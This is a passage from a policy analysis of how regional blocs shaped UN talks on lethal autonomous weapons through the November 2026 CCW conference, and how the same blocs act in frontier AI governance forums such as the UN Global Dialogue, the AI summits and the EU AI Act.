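The same monitors counted speeches at the expert group's March 2026 session, where 49 countries spoke for themselves or for a group. They report that 26 spoke at least five times and name 25 of them. Of those 25, six are EU members (Austria, France, Ireland, Italy, Spain and Sweden), five belong to CELAC (Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Mexico and Panama), one belongs to ASEAN (Singapore), and none is African. The table shows these figures alongside the votes and signatures.

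| Bloc | Voted yes, December 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Spoke at least five times, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 22 of 27 | 14 | 6 |
| AU | 51 of 54 | 3 | 0 |
| ASEAN | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 |
| CELAC | 30 of 33 | 12 | 5 |

The EU had the lowest share of yes votes but the most signatories and frequent speakers. African states voted almost unanimously in New York but rarely spoke as individual governments in Geneva. Part of the reason is that all EU members are parties to the CCW, while many African and ASEAN states are not. Money also matters, because speaking five times in a week on details of weapons law requires a specialist who can attend throughout and a government that sends instructions quickly.

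Frequent speaking is also a poor sign of support for a binding instrument. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often, 13 favour one, eight do not and five have not declared a position. Opponents made up almost a third of this group but cast only a handful of the votes in the Assembly. Russia spoke most often. A government that wants to remove words from a draft has to object to each of them, while one that is content can stay quiet. The count also leaves out informal consultations, where delegations may do much of the drafting.

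A group statement can make up for some of this silence. The African Group's speech in March probably added about 20 states to the list of supporters, most of which would not have prepared a speech themselves. It gave the chair evidence that support for the text extended beyond Europe and Latin America. A common EU speech adds fewer names, because the most committed members already speak for themselves and the others can leave the talking to the EU delegation. ASEAN had no common position on autonomous weapons, so Singapore spoke only for itself.

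However, a bloc cannot defend a text through a week of amendments with a single speech. In the final session, 53 states had spoken in their own names by the morning of 4 September, but only Russia, the United States and South Korea had done so at least ten times. Austria and Brazil, which had both reached ten in March, fell short. On the first day, the African Group had asked the other delegations not to weaken the core of the draft. To enforce that request, it would have needed a member ready to object each time a delegation proposed a cut.

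## What a consensus rule does to majority positions: the November 2026 conference

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Agreement was in doubt until that evening. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, Reuters, 2026) reported that American and Russian objections had made diplomats unsure of the result. As the session's scheduled end approached, the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and asked delegations to return at half past seven. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on Saturday, before the text was published (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

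At the CCW's review conference, the parties then had to decide what to do with the report. Most wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but the conference ended without a mandate to do so.

### The text the experts agreed in September

Austria had complained of late deletions by a few delegations. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, names the United States and Russia as the delegations that removed or diluted widely supported provisions. Løvold also quotes a person familiar with the talks, who described this to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts".

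One of the cuts concerns human control. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On the last evening, Türkiye's delegate referred to the final wording as "control and human judgment", according to the UN's automatic transcript. In that order, "human" describes only the judgement. The US delegation had rejected the phrase "human control" in March, and the new order avoids it.

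Some changes strengthened the text. In December, it said that states "should" take most of the measures on legal reviews, testing and training. Türkiye's delegate listed six paragraphs of the final version that use "must", including one on legal reviews. The observers who had asked in January for a duty to review new weapons therefore got it, although Türkiye said it would read "must" as restating its existing obligations.

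The description of an autonomous weapon also changed. Earlier drafts referred to weapons and "functionally integrated" technological components. The final text requires only that the weapons and components are "operating together" and that the combination can find and attack a target without an operator's intervention. The chair told delegations that this meant the same thing, but the lawyer Aurel Sari disputes that in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A military weather station can send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the old wording would have excluded the station. Sari argues that under the new wording, any sensor or computer that might feed a targeting process could count as part of a weapon, and states might then have to conduct a legal review of it. It is unclear whether the delegations intended this.

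The final text also refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". A strict reading could exclude a weapon that destroys an empty vehicle. Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, including the manner of engagement. The text therefore covers a weapon that can kill even if its maker designed it to destroy equipment. He added that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

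The chair also had to explain an exception for a "specific group of targets". In his reading, if soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, the formation is such a group. If they tell the weapon to attack a category, such as tanks, and it finds the individual tanks itself, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The exception could become a loophole, because an army may be able to describe many attacks as aimed at a particular formation. The chair's reading is only in the record of the meeting, so a government that dislikes it can later argue that it never agreed.

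The experts recommended to the review conference that the parties endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the group would continue. The chair explained this at the preparatory meeting a week later, according to the United Nations transcript. Neither recommendation committed anyone to negotiate.

### From regional blocs to coalitions

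The African Group had asked for a negotiating mandate in August, and the EU had promised in July to work towards negotiations. But the detailed proposals for the mandate came from coalitions of individual states and from the chair of the committee on autonomous weapons.

The push for treaty negotiations began with the joint statement that Brazil read in September 2025. According to sharing4good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, the signatories considered the rolling text a "sufficient basis" both for completing the expert group's task and for negotiating an instrument. They were answering governments that wanted to keep discussing the elements. On 22 October 2026, an Irish-led coalition of 50 states, including Brazil, France, Germany, Italy and Mexico, called on the conference to agree a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot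 Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

By 14 October, a smaller coalition of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already submitted a draft mandate for a group that would meet for 25 days in 2027, in three sessions, and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The expert group had met for ten days a year. The draft listed no prohibitions or restrictions, but it required negotiators to build on the experts' conclusions, in particular the agreed elements.

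Three of the seven belong to the EU and three to CELAC, and none is African, Asian or Arab. In the five-member model, a coalition like this can write a stricter text than any bloc, because governments that dislike the text don't sign. The members at 8 and 9 could publish a text at 8 together, twice as strict as the group of five could agree on under unanimity, but it would represent fewer states. Ireland would have had to persuade Poland to get a one-year deadline into an EU position, but it could put one into a paper with New Zealand without Poland's agreement.

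The coalitions also had limits that a bloc doesn't. No one had authorised the seven to bargain for the other 43 states in the October statement, or for the African Group. A coalition has no standing procedure for deciding when to give way, so each government must judge for itself whether the next concession is acceptable. Løvold expected the outcome to depend on whether the supporters of new law could stay together.

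On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, circulated his own draft. He proposed negotiations on a "draft protocol", to be completed by 2028, with 15 days of meetings in each of the two years. His plan allowed five more days of meetings than the seven-country plan but would finish a year later. Løvold reports that Schialer and the Swiss president-designate of the conference, Julien Thöni, began closed consultations with missions on 28 October.

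### What the main governments wanted

Russia had argued at the preparatory meeting that the expert group should continue as "a forum for discussions", that existing law was enough, and that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. The United States preferred a five-year process towards a non-binding text. It generally wanted each state to apply controls in line with humanitarian law. The Pentagon had set up its own working group on autonomous weapons. Asked about Schialer's draft, the State Department said it did not comment on ongoing negotiations. Israel also opposed a timetable for a binding instrument.

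Britain did not join the October statement. In September its delegate had called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work and asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the experts' consensus. China wanted to develop rules within the CCW and to reach a mutually acceptable mandate by consensus. Neither government asked for a protocol or ruled one out.

France and Germany signed the October call for a negotiating mandate, but at the conference they were reportedly among the states that resisted being bound. A government could sign that call and still object to deciding in advance that the result would be a treaty. Bot Mutiny's summary links the 50 states to the plan for 25 days in 2027, but only seven had submitted that plan, and only about a dozen supported a one-year deadline at the conference.

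Other states wanted more than the chair's draft. Norway asked in the First Committee for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". Egypt, a signatory with no say in the consensus, wanted negotiations to end within a fixed period.

Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 states more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The difference matters because a government that is only open to a treaty may give it up easily. The table compares this total with the other measures of support that autumn.

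| What the states supported | Number | How they expressed it |
|---|---|---|
| A binding protocol within one year | About 12 | Speeches and a proposal at the conference |
| A strict negotiating mandate | 50 | Joint statement, 22 October |
| A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one | 98 | Campaign's count at mid-conference |
| Negotiations on "an instrument", legal form open | 163 | First Committee vote, 29 October |

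The figures are not strictly comparable, because signing, speaking and voting take different amounts of effort, and some of the 163 are not CCW parties. But support shrank as the commitment grew more definite. The treaty's supporters would probably have won a vote, but under consensus the extra names helped only if they changed the position of Russia or the United States.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

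The conference lost much of its first day, 16 November, to the dispute over observers' speaking rights. On Tuesday Pakistan's delegate told the others that they faced "one defining decision that makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". On Wednesday the Red Cross appealed to states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). By then a clear majority had backed negotiations on a protocol by 2028.

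The wording then changed over the last two days, mostly in a closed meeting. The table shows the sequence of changes as Løvold reconstructed it. Square brackets mark words that at least one delegation disputes.

| When | What the group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October, Schialer's draft | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", in brackets | "Protocol" or "instrument or instruments", in brackets |
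| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol"; then an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol"; then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

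Thursday's alternatives came almost directly from the expert group's 2023 mandate, reprinted in UN (2025), to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". A delegation that wanted "consider and formulate" back was asking the group to carry on as before. Delegates also argued that day about what a new text would do. A heavily qualified sentence in the draft said that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". The words "where necessary" favoured Russia, which holds that no new rules are necessary.

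Friday's "framework protocol" confused the delegates, according to Løvold. The CCW is already a framework, and nobody seemed to know what another framework within it would be. The term may have appealed to a drafter because it kept the word "protocol" for one side while suggesting to the other that the document would contain little. Euronews published *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) that afternoon, on the day the conference was due to end.

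During the night, the supporters of a treaty gave up that legal form in stages, each time further postponing the decision on whether the result would be binding. By two in the morning, they were offering to negotiate "an instrument", with no promise that it would be a treaty. The First Committee had called for negotiations on "an instrument" three weeks earlier with 163 votes, and the African Group had used the same words in August and the EU's ministers in July. The majority had retreated to the minimum that its largest blocs had already agreed on among themselves.

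Russia refused that too. It reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. The conference adopted the result just before five, according to Bot Mutiny. The adopted text was weaker than the blocs' common positions because it lacked those words.

There was no public record of the closed meeting, and Løvold, who favours new rules, does not say who proposed each wording, though he names Russia as the objector at the end. He also doesn't report whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock text. It may have been content with an instrument of uncertain legal force, or it may have kept quiet because Russia was already blocking the text. Under consensus, once one government objects, other reluctant governments never have to reveal what they would have accepted, including any European government that was uneasy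 about a treaty.

### Why the majority gave way

Delegates in the corridors said that Russia was playing a two-level game, using the narrow range of agreements acceptable at home as leverage in the talks. The head of its delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Other delegations could not check this at three in the morning. But the claim was weak evidence of a real constraint, since Russia's government had been able to read Schialer's draft for four weeks and could have changed his instructions.

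If the model is right, Russia also had something to lose, because a state that wanted no limits and didn't mind the talks ending would have rejected any mandate. Russia had said in September that it wanted the group to continue and that discussions elsewhere would be counterproductive. If it meant this, the majority could have threatened to let the mandate lapse and take the subject out of the CCW. Russia might then have accepted a somewhat stronger text to keep the talks in a forum where it has a veto.

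The threat would have worked only if Russia believed it, and the majority's positions made it hard to believe. The EU had committed itself to work within the CCW. Britain and China, whose consent any mandate also needed, wanted the subject to stay there. Many treaty supporters probably preferred a treaty that included Russia and the United States, however remote the chance, to one without them. Losing the expert group would have hurt these governments, but it would have been mainly an inconvenience for Russia, so the majority made the concessions.

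A delegation that gave way at midnight could believe that the next formula would be the last. In hindsight, the supporters gained nothing from their earlier concessions, because Russia objected to negotiating at all, not only to the legal form. They might have done better to ask first, on Thursday, whether Russia would agree to negotiate any kind of instrument. But they would still have had to choose between a weak mandate and none.

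### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The conference gave the expert group two more years to draft, by consensus, an instrument on autonomous weapons. The group is then to recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. The parties then have to decide. Russia and the United States will therefore be able to object separately to the instrument's content, the group's recommendation and the parties' adoption of it.

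The new mandate goes beyond the old one because the group must now produce the instrument itself, rather than "elements" for others to turn into one. The verb is also less weak than the fight over it suggests. In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee delivered a treaty five years later. However, that mandate specified a convention, while the November one specifies only "an instrument", the word that let everyone agree in 2023.

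Before the conference, Løvold predicted that the two governments would push for voluntary measures instead of law, a form of consensus that gave each a veto, and an extension with no firm end date. They got the veto, but the text is not explicitly voluntary, since a protocol remains possible, and the work is due to end in 2028. Five years would have suited the United States better, so supporters of a treaty gained something on timing.

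### Step forward or empty agreement

News reports of the decision had almost opposite headlines. The Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed. The headline of Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) suggests a success, though the article also cites a diplomat as saying that military powers had imposed many obstacles. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, was closer to the middle and included "no firm commitment" in its headline.

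Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion and said the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The Red Cross said it regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called it "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Stop Killer Robots objected that a diluted mandate would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, argued that armies were already using the technology while diplomats waited.

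The Swiss can fairly say that no better text was available that night. Whether they are right to claim progress depends on what the group does next, and the CCW's history gives little reason for confidence. Its latest protocol, from 2003, covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war. The CCW last added rules on the use of a weapon in 1996, when it tightened those on mines.

The critics' strongest evidence is that the mandate omits the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". That phrase would have let a delegation reject a purely descriptive text as out of order. Russia can now argue that restating existing law would fulfil the mandate. However, the elements agreed in September remain, including the word "must" in several paragraphs, and the experts will presumably draft from them. A future instrument could be fairly detailed but not binding.

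### Two treaties made outside the CCW

Some supporters of a treaty now want to negotiate it outside the CCW. States have done this twice with other weapons, after similar disappointments in the CCW.

The first case was anti-personnel mines. A CCW review conference that began in 1995 and ended in May 1996 tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited pro-ban governments to Ottawa. Fifty took part fully, and others observed. The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them at the end by inviting everyone back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Austria supplied the draft, and the final conference met in Oslo in September 1997 under a rule that let a two-thirds majority adopt a text if there was no consensus. The United States demanded several changes, including an exception for the mines in Korea, and withdrew its proposals when the others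 refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

Some regional blocs helped more than others. The Organisation of African Unity, the AU's predecessor, held a conference of experts near Johannesburg in May 1997 that rallied African governments behind a ban, and many of them opposed exceptions in Oslo. Central American foreign ministers had already promised in 1996 to make their region free of mines. The EU had a common policy of working to eliminate mines, but its members disagreed about where to negotiate, and some preferred the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum that works by consensus. EU members ended up signing individually, and Finland stayed out until 2012. In South-East Asia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand signed, while Singapore and Viet Nam did not.

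The second case began at the CCW's review conference of November 2006, which failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller ones. Norway announced its own negotiating process as the conference ended. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. African governments met in Livingstone, Zambia, in spring 2008 and called for a total ban. In Dublin that May, 107 states adopted the text, and Britain gave up its last cluster munitions during the conference. The EU was divided again, and members including Finland, Greece, Poland and Romania did not join.

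The table shows how similar the outcomes were.

| | Mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Setback in the CCW | Rules without a ban, 1996 | No mandate to negotiate, 2006 |
| Government that started the process | Canada | Norway |
| Time from launch to signing | 14 months | 22 months from the first Oslo meeting |
| First signatories | 122 | 94 |
| Major powers that stayed out | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India |

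The treaties changed the behaviour of the states that joined. Parties to the mine convention have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the open trade in mines has almost ended. The treaties did not stop Russia from laying mines across Ukraine or firing cluster munitions there. The United States, which had exported neither weapon for years, sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and mines in 2024. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states have since left the mine convention, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions convention. The commitments have therefore been weakest where governments expect a war.

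In 2011, the United States and others tried to adopt a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states refused, mostly because they saw it as permission to use weapons that their own convention prohibited. A consensus rule protects states that are satisfied with the status quo, and the supporters of a ban were satisfied by then because they already had a treaty. If states negotiated a treaty on autonomous weapons elsewhere, they could block a weak text in the CCW the same way.

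### Could it work for autonomous weapons?

Several of the governments involved have done this before. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, four of the seven that proposed the 25-day mandate, were in the small group that led the cluster munitions process with Norway, as was Peru.

Autonomous weapons are a harder subject for a treaty than mines were. Armies had used mines for decades and many generals thought they could manage without them, but armies in Ukraine are still finding out how useful autonomous weapons are. A treaty also could not rely on other states noticing a breach. Anyone can recognise a mine, but an observer who sees a drone hit a tank cannot tell whether a person chose the tank. The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions could cite thousands of identified victims, and the reported civilian deaths from autonomous weapons in Ukraine are not yet on that scale.

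Supporters can reply that a treaty would influence more than its members. Companies that sell to many countries might design their weapons to meet its rules, and banks and insurers might avoid companies that don't. This happened to some extent with cluster munitions, which several Western manufacturers stopped making. The effect would be smaller for autonomy, which is often software that a buyer can switch on.

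The blocs differ in how readily they could support a process outside the CCW. CARICOM's 2023 declaration already favoured the General Assembly, so its members would have the least to change. The African Group addressed its August request to the CCW and would need a new agreement to support a process elsewhere. The EU's members could join one by one, as they did in 1997 and 2008. ASEAN's members would probably split, as they did over mines.

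Belgium gave the clearest warning of any government before the conference, telling the First Committee in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence in the capacity of the CCW". Switzerland has since defended the new mandate as a reason to continue in the CCW, but Løvold concludes that states serious about these weapons will have to go elsewhere. The Irish-led coalition of October had 50 members, as many as took part fully in Ottawa in 1996. But those 50 had asked for negotiations inside the CCW, and the November mandate gives any that would rather wait a reason to do so until 2028.

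## Where frontier AI is negotiated and how the same blocs behave there

Talks on frontier AI have nothing like the expert group's draft. As of December 2026, no forum has a mandate to negotiate binding international limits on the most capable models. Governments discuss these models at a yearly UN meeting and a series of summits, and the United States and China occasionally discuss them with each other. The Council of Europe has a treaty on AI, but it was written mainly for other risks. Most of the blocs in the weapons talks are active in at least one of these forums. They mostly ask for access to the technology and say much less about extreme risks, such as models that help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or that people can no longer control.

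### The UN dialogue and its scientific panel

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the General Assembly set its terms in August 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025). The resolution that set those terms, 79/325, also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, in Geneva or New York, and covers only civilian AI.

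Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). They had no text to negotiate, and the two co-chairs, ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of what they had heard. Unlike in the CCW, a government could not block a sentence it disliked, but it also did not have to accept that sentence as its own position.

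The panel has 40 experts, who serve in their personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the American objection alone would have blocked the appointments.

The panel warned in its preliminary report, presented on the Dialogue's first morning, that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Much of the report concerns the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few countries. One of the experts told delegates that most people underestimate the possibility that AI systems will keep becoming more intelligent.

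The UN had advertised the meeting partly as a discussion of extreme risks. On the eve of the Dialogue, its news service asked whether AI could benefit humanity without causing "catastrophic harm", in an article republished by Global Issues (2026). Guterres then called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to evaluate their risks, according to the automatic transcript on the UN's *Setting the Scene* page.

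Few governments took up the subject. In the ministers' segment, 52 governments spoke for themselves, according to a count of the speakers in that transcript and the second day's, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Spain's minister said AI is multiplying risks, including biological ones. Georgia's president wanted to prevent "existential risks". Eswatini's prime minister came closest to the problem of control when he argued that AI systems should not be allowed to "determine their own growth path outside clear human authority". Nobody proposed a cap on model capabilities.

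The programme did not help, because it combined safe AI and the compatibility of different countries' rules in one session. Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister who co-chaired it, argued that the world needs a common way to prove that companies and governments are following AI principles. She wanted states to agree on shared terms, comparable risk classes and compatible incident-reporting systems before the next Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* transcript. Rules for frontier models would need much of this, but it is also useful for hospital software.

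*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page by the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), lists four areas of emerging convergence that the co-chairs found: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Frontier risks were not among them. Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include red lines, such as a ban on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

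No government had a veto, so the omission was not due to one state's objection. A summary of convergence favours subjects that many delegations raise, and most had raised access. Earlier consultations showed a similar pattern. IT-Online (2026) reports that among more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only kind of contributor to give capacity-building a leading place. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

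### Summits, a European treaty and two governments

The AI summits initially focused on frontier risks. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, joined the EU in warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons or that evades human oversight. China did not sign. Sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing such risks.

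Later hosts widened the agenda. The Paris summit of February 2025 dealt largely with jobs, energy and the public interest. China, India and the African Union Commission signed its statement, but Britain and the United States refused. India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 focused on access, skills and economic growth. More than 80 countries and organisations, this time including Britain and the United States as well as China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that addressed safety only in general terms. At the Dialogue, India's minister of state for external affairs listed the summit's principles as human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse.

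Each government endorses these texts separately, as at the REAIM summits on military AI. The host decides the subject. Britain wanted to discuss frontier risks and India wanted to discuss development, and each largely succeeded. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva from 21 June 2027.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the EU. Its AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires the states that join it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. A compromise lets each party choose how to address private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. The convention excludes national defence, as does the Council's founding statute, and exempts activities that protect national security. It has no specific rules on loss of control or mass-casualty weapons, though each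 party must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

The European Commission negotiated the convention, the first treaty on AI, on the EU's behalf and signed it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay and the United States also took part in the negotiations, but no African or ASEAN state did.

China and the United States hold most of the world's frontier models, and no bloc takes part in their bilateral talks. Their officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow, but it directly addressed an extreme risk, which few larger forums have done. Relations have since become more competitive, and Brookings titled its July 2026 briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

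| Forum | How it reaches a result | Main result so far | Extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Co-chairs write a summary | Four areas of convergence, July 2026 | Some speakers raised them, but they are not among the four areas |
| Scientific Panel | Experts write a report | Preliminary report, July 2026 | Warning that safeguards lag behind capabilities |
| AI summits | Each government decides whether to endorse | Voluntary declarations | Central in 2023 and 2024, marginal in 2026 |
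| Council of Europe convention | Binds the states that ratify it | Open for signature since 2024 | No specific rules; national defence excluded |
| US–China contacts | Both must agree | Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | One narrow commitment |

### The European Union: strict at home, modest in Geneva

The EU is the only bloc in this comparison with binding rules on frontier models. Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which names four such risks: loss of control; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation;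 and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026.

The EU could go this far because the Act is a law for the single market, which a qualified majority of governments can pass together with the Parliament. A position on weapons needs all 27 governments to agree. The EU has therefore regulated the risk that a chatbot helps someone make a nerve agent, even though it cannot call for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

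In Geneva the EU asked for much less. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official speaking for the Union and its members, said frontier AI was reaching capabilities that nobody could have imagined a few weeks earlier, and warned that criminals could use AI to damage power grids. According to EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), the EU also wanted to avoid "a race to the bottom" in which developers pursue advances at any cost. But Viola did not ask other governments to adopt binding rules, and he did not mention the risks of biological weapons or loss of control. He offered to share the EU's experience and supported the scientific panel.

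The modest tone fits a meeting that had no text to negotiate, and the members may not have agreed on anything stronger. The Dutch minister argued that compatible national rules did not mean "one rulebook for the world". Luxembourg's prime minister went further than Viola, saying governments must be ready to set binding international rules where voluntary principles fall short, though he was speaking about military AI. Germany announced a national institute to evaluate advanced systems.

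### Africa: compute, money and a seat

African leaders rarely speak individually in the weapons talks, but 18 of the 52 governments in the ministers' segment of the Dialogue were African. They made similar complaints. Libya's leader said the continent has fewer than 2% of the world's data centres, and Uganda's minister said it has less than 1% of AI computing power. Malawi's minister said poor countries must meet the same standards as others without the same means, so they have to choose between accepting unacceptable risks and being left behind.

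These demands follow the AU's texts. Its Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in 2024, treats AI mainly as a means of development, with safety and ethics as conditions for adopting it. In April 2026 the AU Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to speed up an African Fund for AI, which would pay for infrastructure and start-ups. The Council also backed data localisation, technology transfer and the disclosure of source code. It hoped a network of national AI centres would help Africa speak with "a common and influential African voice".

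African governments have sometimes moved faster outside the AU's formal procedures. Rwanda's minister told the Dialogue that 49 African countries, the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance for digital development, had adopted an Africa Declaration on AI in Kigali in 2025. The declaration was a conference text, like the Belén communiqué, and set out plans for a fund that the Council was still asking for a year later.

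Even so, nobody read out an African Group statement in the ministers' segment in Geneva, although Lesotho and Uganda aligned themselves with one. The group may have submitted it in writing, or time may have run out before its speaker's turn.

African governments have had more success in getting seats. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda co-chairs a new global commission on AI whose members include an AU commissioner and ministers from Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Commission for Global AI Governance*. But a report by The Lawyers Hub, a policy organisation in Nairobi, and the French development agency found that Africa's growing ability to regulate AI has not given it much say over global rules, as described by iAfrica (2026). The report recommended a standing dialogue between AU and EU regulators and a $200 million fund to build up that ability.

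Extreme risks hardly feature in this debate, even among critics of the AU's approach. Dersso and Habu want the Peace and Security Council to study energy and water use, job losses and surveillance as well as military uses of AI, but they do not list loss of control. This is understandable, since Eswatini or Malawi can do little about a model in a Californian data centre, while their governments deal with problems of electricity and skills every day.

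### ASEAN: voluntary guides and Singapore's research

ASEAN published a guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024 and an expanded guide to generative AI a year later. Both are voluntary and address companies and governments that use AI. In 2025 ASEAN's leaders agreed to set up an AI safety network through which members could share expertise. The approach resembles that of the defence ministers in Penang.

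Four ASEAN members spoke in the ministers' segment, and none delivered a joint statement for the bloc. Indonesia summed up its position as "capacity before compliance", meaning that poorer countries need support before others hold them to common standards. Thailand warned against fragmented rules and offered itself as a place to test them. Cambodia wanted regulators to exchange information on new capabilities and incidents.

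Singapore has done the most on frontier risks. Its minister told the Dialogue that much about AI risks is still unknown and pointed to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that scientists from several countries drew up there in 2025. Those priorities include ways to keep control of advanced systems. Singapore was also a founding member of the international network of government AI safety institutes, along with Kenya and the EU. As in the weapons talks, it prefers technical work and voluntary standards, and it acts in its own name.

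Voluntary guides may still have some effect across borders. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told the session on safe AI that Japan was comparing ASEAN's framework for advanced models with the Hiroshima Process, the G7's voluntary code for developers. He said they had many more points in common than gaps, and attributed most of the gaps to social and cultural differences. But voluntary frameworks can match closely because they contain few strict requirements.

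### Latin America and the Caribbean: organisers without a common text

Latin American governments did much of the work to build the UN forums. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations that created the Dialogue and the panel, and El Salvador co-chaired the first session. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77. Costa Rica had played a similar role in the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

No one spoke for CELAC, CARICOM or any Caribbean government in the ministers' segment, though. Costa Rica's minister complained that the region has more than 660 million people but attracts only 1% of global investment in AI. She wanted countries to be able to assess risks, influence standards and keep a fair share of the value AI creates. Guatemala asked for systems that work in Indigenous languages, and Chile proposed an international network for testing AI under common rules.

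These governments share an interest in access, but they have not made a strong regional demand on frontier AI like the one they made on autonomous weapons in 2023. Their ministerial meetings on AI, which began in Santiago that year, have mostly produced texts on ethics and regional cooperation. Nobody seems to have organised an equivalent of the Belén conference for extreme risks. A campaign on those risks would also have less to build on, because a treaty draft and a decade of talks on autonomous weapons already existed when Costa Rica called that conference.

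### The Group of 77 and BRICS: development first

The Group of 77 told the Dialogue that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for permanent support for capacity-building, voluntary financing, practical results from the Dialogue and better coordination among UN bodies. It presented the panel's report as scientific confirmation of developing countries' complaints about concentration, but did not mention the warning about safeguards. It measured success by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, financing and technology.

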